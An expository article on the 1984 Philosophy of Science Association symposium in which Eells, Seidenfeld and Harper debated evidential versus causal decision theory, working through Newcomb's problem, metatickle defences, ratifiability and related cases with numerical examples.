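# The 1984 PSA symposium on causal decision theory: Eells, Seidenfeld and Harper

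## Newcomb's problem and the two rules of choice the symposium disputed

Decision theory asks how an agent with certain beliefs and desires ought to choose among the acts open to them. At its biennial meeting in 1984, the Philosophy of Science Association (PSA) held a symposium on the dispute over whether a choice should depend on everything an act would be evidence for, or only on what the act can bring about. Ellery Eells, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the main paper. Teddy Seidenfeld, of Washington University, commented on it, and William Harper, of the University of Western Ontario, commented on both. The papers appeared in 1985 in the second volume of *PSA 1984*, edited by P. D. Asquith and P. Kitcher, with Eells on pages 177–200, Seidenfeld on 201–212 and Harper on 213–228.

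The rule based on evidence is called evidential decision theory, and the rule based on effects is called causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1985), Eells argued that the evidential theory already gives the causal theory's answers, provided that agents who apply it monitor their own deliberation. Seidenfeld replied in *Comments on Causal Decision Theory* (1985) that he saw no new flaw in ordinary conditional expected utility, the quantity an agent should maximise under the evidential theory. Harper defended the causal theory in *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory* (1985). He added the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that, assuming the agent has chosen the act, no alternative has a higher expected utility.

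### The boxes and the predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case at the centre of the dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

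| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We assume that the agent cares only about money and that every extra dollar matters as much as the one before, so dollar amounts can serve as utilities. We write u(A, S) for the utility of doing act A when the world is in state S. Here the states are the two possible forecasts.

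Evidential decision theory ranks acts by

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S),

where P(S | A) is the probability the agent gives to state S on the supposition that they do A, and the sum runs over all the states. Eells described the idea behind the formula as performing the act that would be the best possible evidence that good outcomes are coming and bad ones are not. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, in the sense that the forecast matches the act with probability 0.99 whichever act the agent performs. Then

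V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The evidential formula favours one box by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory, for states that the act cannot influence, ranks acts by

U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A, S).

The only change is in the weights. They are now the agent's plain probabilities for the states, the same for every act, because the predictor has finished and nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the box. Write p for the agent's probability that the million is there:

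U(one box) = p × $1,000,000,

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing has the higher utility by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of p, though p depends on what the agent expects to do. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to take one box or two, and who trusts the 99% figure, must give the million a probability of one half, so the utilities are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Someone 90% sure of one-boxing puts p at 0.892, which gives $892,000 and $893,000.

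An agent's probabilities for their own acts enter the evidential formula too, though less visibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition of P(S | A) as the ratio of P(S and A) to P(A), which exists only if P(A) is above zero. So an agent who uses V with this definition must, while still deliberating, give a positive probability to each act they are considering.

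The two formulas give the same result whenever P(S | A) equals P(S), that is, whenever the act is no evidence about the state. They give different results in Newcomb's problem because the act is strong evidence about a state it does not affect.

The two rules disagree even when the agent's act is only weak evidence of what was predicted. If the predictor's accuracy is a, the same for both acts, then V(one box) is a × $1,000,000 and V(both boxes) is $1,001,000 − a × $1,000,000. These are equal when a is 0.5005, and V favours one box at any higher accuracy. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general condition. The rules disagree if and only if the average of the predictor's accuracy given one-boxing and its accuracy given two-boxing exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. An agent who values each extra dollar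 less than the last will have a somewhat larger r, but this raises the threshold very little. Even if the thousand were worth a hundredth of the million, any accuracy above 50.5% would be enough.

This low threshold was part of Lewis's answer to people who dismiss the problem as science fiction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people choose separately, and each does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand alone. From one prisoner's side, the payoffs are those in the table, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the forecast. A prisoner need only regard their own choice as a slight clue to the other's, so the two need not be psychological twins. Lewis thought such situations "deplorably common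 in real life". The forecast also need not come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot affect whether the million arrives.

Both camps accept the arithmetic. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000, and defenders of one-boxing see no better mark of a rational choice than that. Lewis argued for taking the thousand because an agent who takes it ends up $1,000 richer than they would have been otherwise, since the choice doesn't affect whether they get the million. On this view, the averages compare people who mostly had different boxes in front of them. Among agents with a full box, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among agents with an empty box. Causal theorists therefore say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be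 wise to become disposed to one-box before the prediction is made, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are in place. That reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a rule should be judged by how well its followers do.

### Dominance, and what "99% accurate" means

Lewis is reasoning by dominance. One act dominates another when it does better in every state, and two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 in each column of the table. The agent therefore seems not to need probabilities.

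However, dominance reasoning can fail when an act influences which state comes about. In the encyclopedia's example, a student doesn't study because they reason that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail. Suppose a pass is worth 100, studying costs 10, and studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Not studying is better by 10 in each state, but its expected utility is only 0.3 × 100 = 30, against 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70 for studying. Evidential and causal theorists agree that the student should study. They disagree only where the act is a sign of the state but doesn't cause it.

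The choice of states matters for the same reason. Newcomb's problem can also be described using the states "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor was right and nothing if wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if right and $1,001,000 if wrong. Neither act dominates. If one put the plain probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 into the formula for U, one-boxing would win by $990,000 to $11,000, exactly as it does under V. The causal theorist does not allow this, because the forecast is already in place and the agent's act settles whether it was right, so these states are not beyond the act's influence. The result under U therefore depends heavily on the proviso attached to the formula, and an agent needs some view about what causes what to apply it.

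Seidenfeld took a further difficulty from Isaac Levi's "Newcomb's Many Problems" (1975), which is that calling a predictor 99% accurate can mean two things. It can mean that, given either *act*, the probability is 0.99 that the predictor forecast it, which is the figure used in the calculation of V above. It can also mean that, given either *forecast*, the probability is 0.99 that the agent does what the predictor forecast. The second figure does not determine the first, because the first also depends on how often the predictor makes each forecast.

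The difference is clear in an extreme case, where a predictor forecasts two-boxing for only 100 of 100 million agents. Of those 100, 99 take both boxes and one does not. The predictor puts in the million for the other 99,999,900, of whom 1%, or 999,999, also take both boxes. Each kind of forecast is right 99% of the time, but all except 99 of the 1,000,098 two-boxers find the million. Their average gain is therefore about $1,000,901, while the one-boxers average slightly under $1,000,000. For an agent who takes these frequencies as their probabilities, V favours taking both boxes, as dominance does.

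If the predictor had made the two forecasts equally often, both readings would have given 99% and the conflict would have returned. So a good forecasting record alone does not make conditional expected utility conflict with dominance. The two conflict only if the matching forecast is highly probable *given the act*, and describing the predictor as "usually right" does not establish that.

### The dispute before 1984

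When Nozick published the problem, the decision theory philosophers knew best was the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which measures an act's desirability by the formula for V. Nozick presented a conflict between that theory and the principle of dominance. As Sobel (1986) recounts in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, philosophers soon came to see a conflict between two conceptions of expected utility, one evidential and one causal. On this view, what matters is that the two formulas recommend different acts, and the fact that two-boxing is a dominant act is incidental.

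The new view seems to go back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain." An agent can be almost sure that one-boxers have full boxes and still doubt that their own box would be full if they took it alone. Since the act does not cause the forecast, the probability of "if I took one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing" is the probability that the forecast *was* one-boxing, and the same goes for two-boxing. Each forecast therefore gets the same weight whichever act is chosen, as in the formula for U. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a 1976 discussion paper printed in 1978, developed the proposal. It was written by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the same Harper who took part in the symposium. They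 used V for an act's value as news and U for its power to achieve the agent's goals, and these letters are still used.

Others wanted a causal theory that relied less on conditionals. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow illustrates the difficulty with a coin bet in which the agent pays $100 for a chance to win $1. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, both get probability zero, and the bet gets an expected utility of zero, so the formula permits a wager that loses money either way. Lewis's 1981 version avoids this. It spreads the agent's probability over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on their present acts, and these can specify chances as well as definite outcomes. Newcomb's problem needs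 only two such hypotheses, one on which the million is there whatever the agent does and one on which it is not. In work from 1980 onwards, Brian Skyrms used complete specifications of the factors outside the agent's influence.

These versions differ much more in what they take as basic than in what they recommend choosing. In the *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of Eells's book on the subject, Skyrms recalled that they soon turned out to be the same theory, given some auxiliary assumptions. He added that the older decision theory of the statistician L. J. Savage can be read as causal too. Jeffrey's theory came to be called "evidential" only by contrast with its new rival. Jeffrey himself did not defend one-boxing and thought that the causal theory gave the right answer.

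In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells argued that maximising conditional expected utility leads to the same prescriptions as dominance and causal decision theory, both in the supposed counterexamples and in general. So Eells and Harper already agreed before the symposium that a rational agent takes both boxes, but they disagreed about whether decision theory needs a causal formula to prescribe that choice.

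## Eells: evidential theory for an agent who monitors deliberation

Eells's case that decision theory can do without a causal formula builds on a simpler idea, the tickle defence. Suppose that a gene causes both lung cancer and an urge to smoke, and that smoking itself does not cause lung cancer. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, but it does no harm. Someone who enjoys smoking will continue if they follow causal decision theory, but will stop if they apply the evidential formula without further thought, because smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

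In an invented population of 1,000 people, 500 carry the gene, and only they feel the urge to smoke. Of the carriers, 450 smoke, and the cancer rate among carriers is 20% whether or not they smoke. Of the other 500, 50 smoke and none get cancer. So 90 of the 500 smokers get cancer (18%), as do 10 of the 500 non-smokers (2%). If smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 1,000, V(smoke) is 10 − 180 = −170 and V(abstain) is −20.

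But an agent who feels the urge knows which group they belong to. In that group the risk is 20% for smokers and non-smokers alike, so V(smoke) is 10 − 200 = −190 and V(abstain) is −200. The evidential formula now favours smoking. The urge *screens off* the act from the cancer, which means that, given the urge, smoking no longer changes the probability of cancer. Philosophers call such a felt sign a tickle. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, applies the idea to Newcomb's problem by imagining an agent whose little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the box.

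### From the tickle to the metatickle

The usual description of Newcomb's problem mentions no tickle, and an agent may feel none. Eells replaced the tickle with the metatickle, which is information about the agent's own beliefs and desires. In a passage of the 1982 book that Huttegger quotes, Eells assumed that the act and the state have a common cause. In Newcomb's problem this would be whatever feature of the agent's thinking the predictor relied on. Eells also assumed that the cause leads a rational person to act by giving them beliefs and desires according to which that act is best, and that the agent believes this. The argument would fail if the cause worked by changing the agent's decision rule. Eells set this possibility aside, arguing that a rational agent will think their training and genetic make-up influence how they reason far more than the common cause does.

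Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, A the act and S the state. If C affects the act only through beliefs and desires, then

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so for an agent who knows T the act is no evidence about C. If the act and the state have no connection except through C, the act is no evidence about the state either:

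P(S | T & A) = P(S | T).

The last step assumes that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. Philosophers call this arrangement a conjunctive fork, and Eells relied on it in 1982. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended the evidential theory without this assumption, using assumptions about rational deliberation instead.

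Suppose, then, that self-knowledge leads an agent in Newcomb's problem to put the chance of the million at 10%, whichever act they consider. The evidential formula gives

V(one box) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

These are the causal theory's figures for p = 0.1. Any other fixed chance would leave the same $1,000 advantage for two-boxing.

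However, self-knowledge has to remove nearly all of the correlation. Khan derives a general condition for this. With these payoffs, V is higher for taking both boxes only if the chance of the million given one-boxing exceeds its chance given two-boxing by less than 0.001. If the agent still put those chances at 10.2% and 10%, V would be $102,000 for one box and $101,000 for two.

In the symposium paper, as Sobel quotes it, Eells counts knowing what one believes and wants as part of monitoring one's deliberation. Eells discussed three kinds of metatickle defence and found weaknesses in all three, but judged one stronger than the others. Eells denied that these weaknesses, or the intricacy of the analysis, gave the causal theory an advantage. The paper also offered an example meant to show that the causal theory needs a metatickle defence too.

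Eells also conceded that a decision theory should preferably apply to less sophisticated agents, as Lewis had argued in 1981. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem if rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted a theory that also applies to people who cannot tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger answers that causal decision theory is idealised too, since its users must weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison takes both theories at their best. That is a reasonable rule for comparing theories, but Lewis's partly rational agent can apply the causal formula to Newcomb's problem without introspection, because two-boxing is the dominant act.

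### Deliberation as a source of evidence

In the version of the defence that Sobel describes, the agent gains this self-knowledge by deliberating. The agent calculates V for each act and inclines tentatively towards the better one. They then treat that inclination as evidence, recalculate V, adjust the inclination, and repeat the process until nothing changes. Eells held that by then the agent's acts will no longer be evidence about anything they do not affect. The beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation are the ones that matter, because the agent acts on them. Jeffrey had made a related proposal in 1981 that did not mention common causes.

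Eells's process requires the agent's act probabilities to change during deliberation. An initially undecided agent facing the 99% accurate predictor finds that V is higher for taking one box, and so becomes more inclined to take one. As the probability of one-boxing rises, so does the probability of the million. The process depends on treating the results of such calculations as evidence, but Seidenfeld objected that calculations of this sort are not evidence.

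However, learning about their own attitudes must change the agent's conditional probabilities as well as the act probabilities. V depends on the probability of the million given each act. If these two probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01 instead of coming together, every recalculation gives the same result and the agent one-boxes.

Skyrms modeled this in work published in 1982 and 1984, and Huttegger reconstructs the model. The probability of an act rises while its V is higher than the other act's, falls while its V is lower, and stays constant when the two are equal. The gap between the two conditional probabilities is wide while the agent is undecided, and shrinks smoothly to zero as they become certain of either act. This seems to be what Eells needed, since an agent who is sure what they will do learns little from doing it.

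Yet the model does not reliably lead to two-boxing. Let q be the probability of two-boxing, and suppose for illustration that the gap is 3.92 × q × (1 − q), which is 0.98 when q is one half. An undecided agent leans towards one box, so q falls. The two acts have equal V when the gap is 0.001, at a q of about 0.00026. If q falls any lower, two-boxing has the higher V and q rises again. The agent therefore settles at roughly one chance in 3,900 of taking both boxes. Only an agent who began more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing would become certain of it. Skyrms writes that the typical agent is nearly sure of one-boxing but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

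Eells replied in "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation" (1984). He kept the shrinking gap but dropped Skyrms's rule for how act probabilities move. In his model the agent also feels some urgency to decide, and so avoids indecision late in deliberation. Eells thought the probability of two-boxing would naturally be very close to 1 or 0 at the moment of choice. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of an agent's preferences among outcomes, so Eells in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone leads to two-boxing. The numbers above support that doubt, since an agent who is in a hurry and 99.97% sure of taking one box could just as easily take only one.

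### Sobel's popcorn problem

Even if deliberation removes the correlation, the two theories may recommend different acts. In Newcomb's problem, both then recommend two-boxing because it is dominant. Sobel constructed a case without a dominant act to show how much this agreement depends on dominance.

A filmgoer wants popcorn but is almost sure that the vendor has sold out. They are also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn. The filmgoer is very suggestible and expects to go for popcorn if and only if the signal prompts them. Sobel described the outcomes only as "very good", "bad", "very bad" and "so-so". The table assigns illustrative utilities to these outcomes and divides the filmgoer's probability among 1,000 equally likely cases.

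| | Popcorn on sale | Popcorn sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Go | utility 10 (18 cases) | utility −10 (2 cases) |
| Stay | utility −5 (10 cases) | utility 0 (970 cases) |

The chance of popcorn is 2.8%, so the causal formula gives −9.44 for going and −0.14 for staying. But there is popcorn in 18 of the 20 cases where the filmgoer goes. V is therefore 8 for going and about −0.05 for staying.

Suppose the filmgoer deliberates as Eells proposed. They incline towards going, take that as a sign of popcorn, and recalculate. Once they are 99% sure of going, they put the chance of popcorn at about 89%. If self-knowledge then makes the act irrelevant to this chance, as Eells wanted, V is 7.8 for going and −4.45 for staying, so the filmgoer goes. An agent who started with the same beliefs and monitored themselves just as closely, but used the causal formula, would have inclined towards staying from the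 start, and stayed. The two agents differ because going is better with these utilities only when the chance of popcorn exceeds 40%, and evidential deliberation raises the filmgoer's estimate above that.

The weakest step is treating the inclination as a sign of popcorn. The signal was supposed to work below awareness, but this inclination came from a calculation. A filmgoer who noticed the difference might leave the chance at 2.8%, and then V would favour staying. Sobel mentioned a variant in which the manager reliably predicts what customers will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. This avoids the problem, because such a manager could foresee a calculation as well as an impulse. But in that version people who go usually find popcorn, so Sobel's judgement that staying is the only sensible course will persuade mainly those who already think it right to take both boxes.

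Eells (1989), in *The popcorn problem*, argued that the case is not a genuine counterexample to the evidential theory or its accompanying theory of deliberation. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, maintained that even ideal evidential and causal agents would act differently in some problems without a dominant act. He also argued that they would hope for different things in some cases where somebody else acts or nobody does, which matters if a theory of rational choice should fit with a theory of rational desire.

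### Slips between choice and act

A correlation can also arise after the agent has chosen. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, used this to argue that causal decision theory is not superfluous. The example, from Bas van Fraassen, is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think very much alike. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner also thinks that either of them might fail to carry out their choice, and that if one fails, the other has probably failed in the same way.

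Suppose a prisoner knows their own beliefs and desires perfectly and has chosen to confess. They can infer that the other prisoner has very probably chosen to confess too. But if they suppose that they fail to carry out that choice, they must suppose that the other prisoner fails as well. V is therefore close to −4 for confessing and −1 for not confessing, although confessing is the dominant act. The metatickle does not help, because such a failure does not result from beliefs, desires and deliberation.

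Eells and Sober required the agent to believe that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the state. They argued that someone who thinks their act will match the state however they deliberate should not regard the problem as one for rational decision at all. Armendt accepts this for the extreme case, but slips can be strongly correlated without making anyone's act inevitable. Eells and Sober also replied that the evidential theory goes wrong only to the extent that standards of rational choice do not apply. Armendt doubts that these standards apply in degrees, and points out that even if they do, the theory still fails in problems where they apply to a considerable degree. Armendt seems to be right. A prisoner who carries out 999 choices in every 1,000 has good reason to deliberate, and the correlation between the rare slips is still enough to reverse the evidential recommendation.

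### Whether causal theory needs a metatickle

Armendt also answered the claim that causal decision theory needs a metatickle defence of its own. Eells and Harper later published a simpler version of the symposium example, with three acts, A, B and C. In it, a reliable predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not-C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
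| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If p is the agent's probability that the predictor forecast C, then U(A) = 1 + 4p, U(B) = 3 − p and U(C) = 2 + 2p. The causal formula ranks B highest when p is below 1/3, C when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A when it is above 1/2. But only B still looks best to an agent who is about to choose it. An agent about to choose A has strong evidence that the forecast was not-C, in which case B pays 3 and A only 1. An agent about to choose C has strong evidence that the forecast was C, in which case A pays 5 and C only 4.

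Eells and Harper both thought B was the right answer whatever the initial value of p. Eells concluded that users of the causal formula must also monitor their deliberation, while Harper preferred to require that a choice be ratifiable. Armendt rejected both additions. If p is 0.6, the utilities are 3.4 for A, 2.4 for B and 3.2 for C, and on his view the agent should choose A. An agent who learns something by deliberating should use it by putting the new p into the same formula. Whether agents learn anything is a separate question from how they should evaluate their acts.

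Armendt also doubted that every plausible way of learning from deliberation would lead to B, and a counterexample is easy to construct. Suppose the agent starts with p at 0.6 and revises it gradually as the probability of choosing C changes. Leaning towards A lowers p. Once p drops below 1/2, C becomes the best act, and leaning towards C raises p again. The agent hovers around 1/2, where A and C are each worth 3 and B is worth 2.5. An agent who jumped at once to near-certainty of A would put p close to zero and switch to B. So monitoring one's deliberation does not by itself guarantee the answer Eells wanted in this case.

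### Huttegger's revival and its limits

In Skyrms's model, the agent stops deliberating as soon as the two acts have equal V, even though each act is still evidence about the box. Huttegger, writing four decades later, sees no reason to stop there, because further thought might reveal more. In the revised model, act probabilities still follow Skyrms's rule, but the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other until they are equal, whether or not the agent is close to a decision, and then stay equal.

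The conditional probability of the million again starts at 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, and the agent at first leans towards one-boxing. When the probabilities have narrowed to 0.6 and 0.4, V is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two, so the agent still leans that way. But once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher V. If both probabilities reach 0.5, for example, V is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. The agent then switches to two-boxing and becomes certain of it. The probabilities need not meet at 0.5, since two-boxing has the higher V wherever they meet.

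The result depends on the assumption that deliberation eventually removes the correlation, and Huttegger grants that it may not. An agent might believe that the predictor knows things about how they choose that introspection would never reveal. Huttegger says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", because something besides their beliefs, desires and decision rule influences the choice. He adds that a causal theorist in that position "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons". But a highly reliable predictor might well know such things, and with these payoffs a remaining gap of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to favour one-boxing. The reconciliation therefore covers only agents who think that introspection shows them almost everything that influences their choice.

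Khan found a different limit by applying Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, a problem in which each act is evidence that the other would have been better. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who reliably predicts the choice, waits in the predicted city. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1. Without deliberation, the evidential formula favours staying, since the traveller will probably die either way and staying avoids that reduction. Some causal theorists instead recommend a mixed strategy in which the probability of fleeing is somewhat below one half.

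Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays, and y the probability that Death is there given that they flee. Then V(stay) = 10x and V(flee) = 9 − 10y, which are equal when x + y = 0.9. If x and y approach each other at the same rate, which Khan considers plausible, their sum stays constant. A traveller who starts with a sum above 0.9 therefore ends up certain of staying, and one who starts below 0.9 ends up certain of fleeing. With a 99% accurate Death, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so the traveller stays. In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation depends instead on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which Huttegger's process is bound to shrink. Deliberation would lead the traveller to the causal theorists' mixed strategy only if x and y moved at unequal rates and met just as the probability of fleeing reached the required value. Khan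 concludes that such a reconciliation looks forced.

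## Seidenfeld: why Newcomb's problem shows no new flaw in expected utility

Seidenfeld denied that Newcomb's problem reveals a new flaw in expected utility theory. He saw no need for anything extra to handle it, such as Eells's agent who monitors deliberation or Harper's causal formula with a test of ratifiability. He did grant that the theory has other real defects: it cannot accommodate the choices that Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had described, and it has no good account of what people learn by calculating.

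In Allais's case, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires the reverse.

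Ellsberg's case raises a similar problem for probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite.

In both cases, thoughtful people have preferences that the theory cannot represent. Newcomb's problem is different, because a one-boxer has ordinary probabilities and utilities, and the conditional formula gives a definite answer. The problem counts against the theory only if that answer is wrong, and Seidenfeld used a series of cases to argue that it isn't.

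### The perfect predictor and Harper's reply

Suppose first that the agent is certain the forecast matches the act. The agent is then also certain that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. The other two outcomes in the table, $1,001,000 and nothing, have probability zero whichever act the agent considers. Seidenfeld concluded that the agent is choosing between a sure million and a sure thousand, which requires no new decision theory.

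Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, called this argument invalid and named Levi and Terence Horgan as others who had used it. He relied on a distinction between an agent's probabilities and objective chances. An agent can be certain what the forecast was, given an act, even though the act does not influence the chance of that forecast. He illustrated this with a game in which two players choose independently. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the opponent's.

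| | Opponent plays B1 | Opponent plays B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Agent plays A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

The opponent's best response to A1 is B1, and the best response to A2 is B2. Suppose the agent is sure that the opponent will work out the agent's choice and respond optimally. Then V(A1) is 3 and V(A2) is 2, so the evidential formula recommends A1. But A2 dominates A1, since it pays 10 instead of 3 against B1 and 2 instead of 0 against B2. If p is the probability of B1, U(A1) is 3p and U(A2) is 2 + 8p, so U(A2) is higher for every p.

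The game reduces to a choice between a sure 3 and a sure 2 only if the agent knows that choosing A1 gives B1 an objective chance of 1 and that choosing A2 does the same for B2. The rules exclude this because they make each player's choice independent of the other's. An agent convinced that they were about to play A1 would expect B1, and would then see that switching to A2 would yield 10.

The correlation in this game comes from ordinary strategic reasoning, without a predictor or psychological twins. Harper contrasted it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent who expects the other player to make a best response expects defection whichever act she chooses, so the evidential formula also recommends defecting.

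Harper is right that an agent can be certain of an outcome, given an act, without the act producing that outcome. But Seidenfeld can accept this and still ask why the agent should care about payoffs they are certain not to get. The game strengthens Harper's case because standard game theory gives A2 as the solution, and an evidential theorist who recommends A1 has to reject that solution. They can do so without contradicting themselves, however, so the game doesn't settle the two sides' disagreement about what makes an outcome sure in the sense that matters for choice.

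### A friend's choice and the price of the proceeds

Seidenfeld also considered a case in which a friend chooses and you only bet on the result. With a 99% accurate predictor, if your friend takes one box, you should give odds of 99 to 1 that the million is there, and a fair price for whatever your friend receives would be $990,000. If your friend takes both boxes, you should give 99 to 1 that the opaque box is empty and pay no more than $11,000 for what your friend receives. These prices are the values of V, and they follow the conditional probabilities even though your friend's choice did not affect what was in the box.

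This makes the evidential figures look less like they rest on a superstition about controlling the past. An investor who paid the same price for both friends' proceeds would waste money, and it is unclear why the friend about to take the boxes should value the proceeds differently from the investor.

Harper's game only partly answers the betting argument. An onlooker who shared the agent's certainty would pay 3 for the proceeds of A1 and 2 for those of A2. If game theory is right to recommend A2, then the act whose proceeds would sell for more is sometimes the wrong act. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the game-theoretic solution, but it gives no independent reason to accept that solution. The 1986 paper doesn't discuss the betting argument.

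A more direct reply accepts the prices and considers what a second box would add. Suppose you have bought a one-boxer's proceeds for $990,000, and someone offers to include the visible box. That adds exactly $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the package is now worth $991,000 to you. A two-boxer's proceeds also consist of the contents of both boxes, but they are worth only $11,000 to you because each friend's choice is evidence about whether the opaque box is full. The causal theorist holds that the friend should consider only the extra $1,000.

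An evidential theorist can answer that the friend is not in your position. You add the visible box after a choice that the predictor has already forecast, while your friend's taking it would itself be the bad news. Both theories therefore agree on every price an outsider would pay but disagree about whether the person choosing should use those prices. The betting case cannot settle that question, though it gives the causal theorist some reason to explain why the agent's valuation should differ from everyone else's.

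### The fallible predictor

When the predictor sometimes errs, the choice is no longer between two sure amounts. Seidenfeld therefore used the states "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly". With these states, neither act dominates, and taking one box has the higher expected utility if the predictor is 99% accurate.

This choice of states can be justified without appealing to the act it recommends. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, explains that Savage's version of expected utility theory requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts. The states "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is incorrect" meet this requirement, because the probability that the predictor is correct is 0.99 whichever act is chosen. The forecasts do not, because their probabilities change with the act. Causal theorists instead require states that the act does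 not influence, which favours the forecasts.

The new states are independent of the acts, as Savage requires, only when the predictor is equally accurate about both acts. If it is right about 99% of one-boxers but 90% of two-boxers, the probability of a correct forecast also depends on the act. The conditional formula still works, giving an expected $990,000 for taking one box and 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 for taking both. Seidenfeld's argument therefore depends on the conditional probabilities, and redescribing the states is only a convenient way to display them.

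### Is a calculation evidence?

Seidenfeld agreed with Eells that decision theory did not need a causal formula, but he rejected the metatickle defence. Eells's agent treats an inclination as evidence, but that inclination comes from a calculation, and Seidenfeld held that calculating from probabilities one already holds provides no new evidence.

He illustrated this with the third decimal place of the square root of 2. Since 1.414² = 1.999396 and 1.415² = 2.002225, the root lies between 1.414 and 1.415, so the digit is 4. The usual theory requires an agent to give every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start, even though someone who does this arithmetic may feel that they have learned something. An agent who thought each of the ten digits equally likely would sell a ticket for ten cents that pays $1 if the digit is 4, and would be certain to lose 90 cents. The calculation corrects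 this agent's probabilities, but it supplies no fact on which a coherent agent could update. In the same way, an agent's probabilities and utilities already determine V, so the agent learns nothing new about the box by calculating it.

The last step, from arithmetic to deliberation, does not fully succeed. It is a mathematical truth that 0.99 × $1,000,000 is $990,000, but it is contingent whether this agent has those probabilities, did the multiplication and now feels inclined to take one box. Someone who calculates the square root of 2 may notice that it took ten minutes, which could be good evidence that they are tired. Likewise, an inclination produced by a calculation can be evidence about the kind of person the predictor examined.

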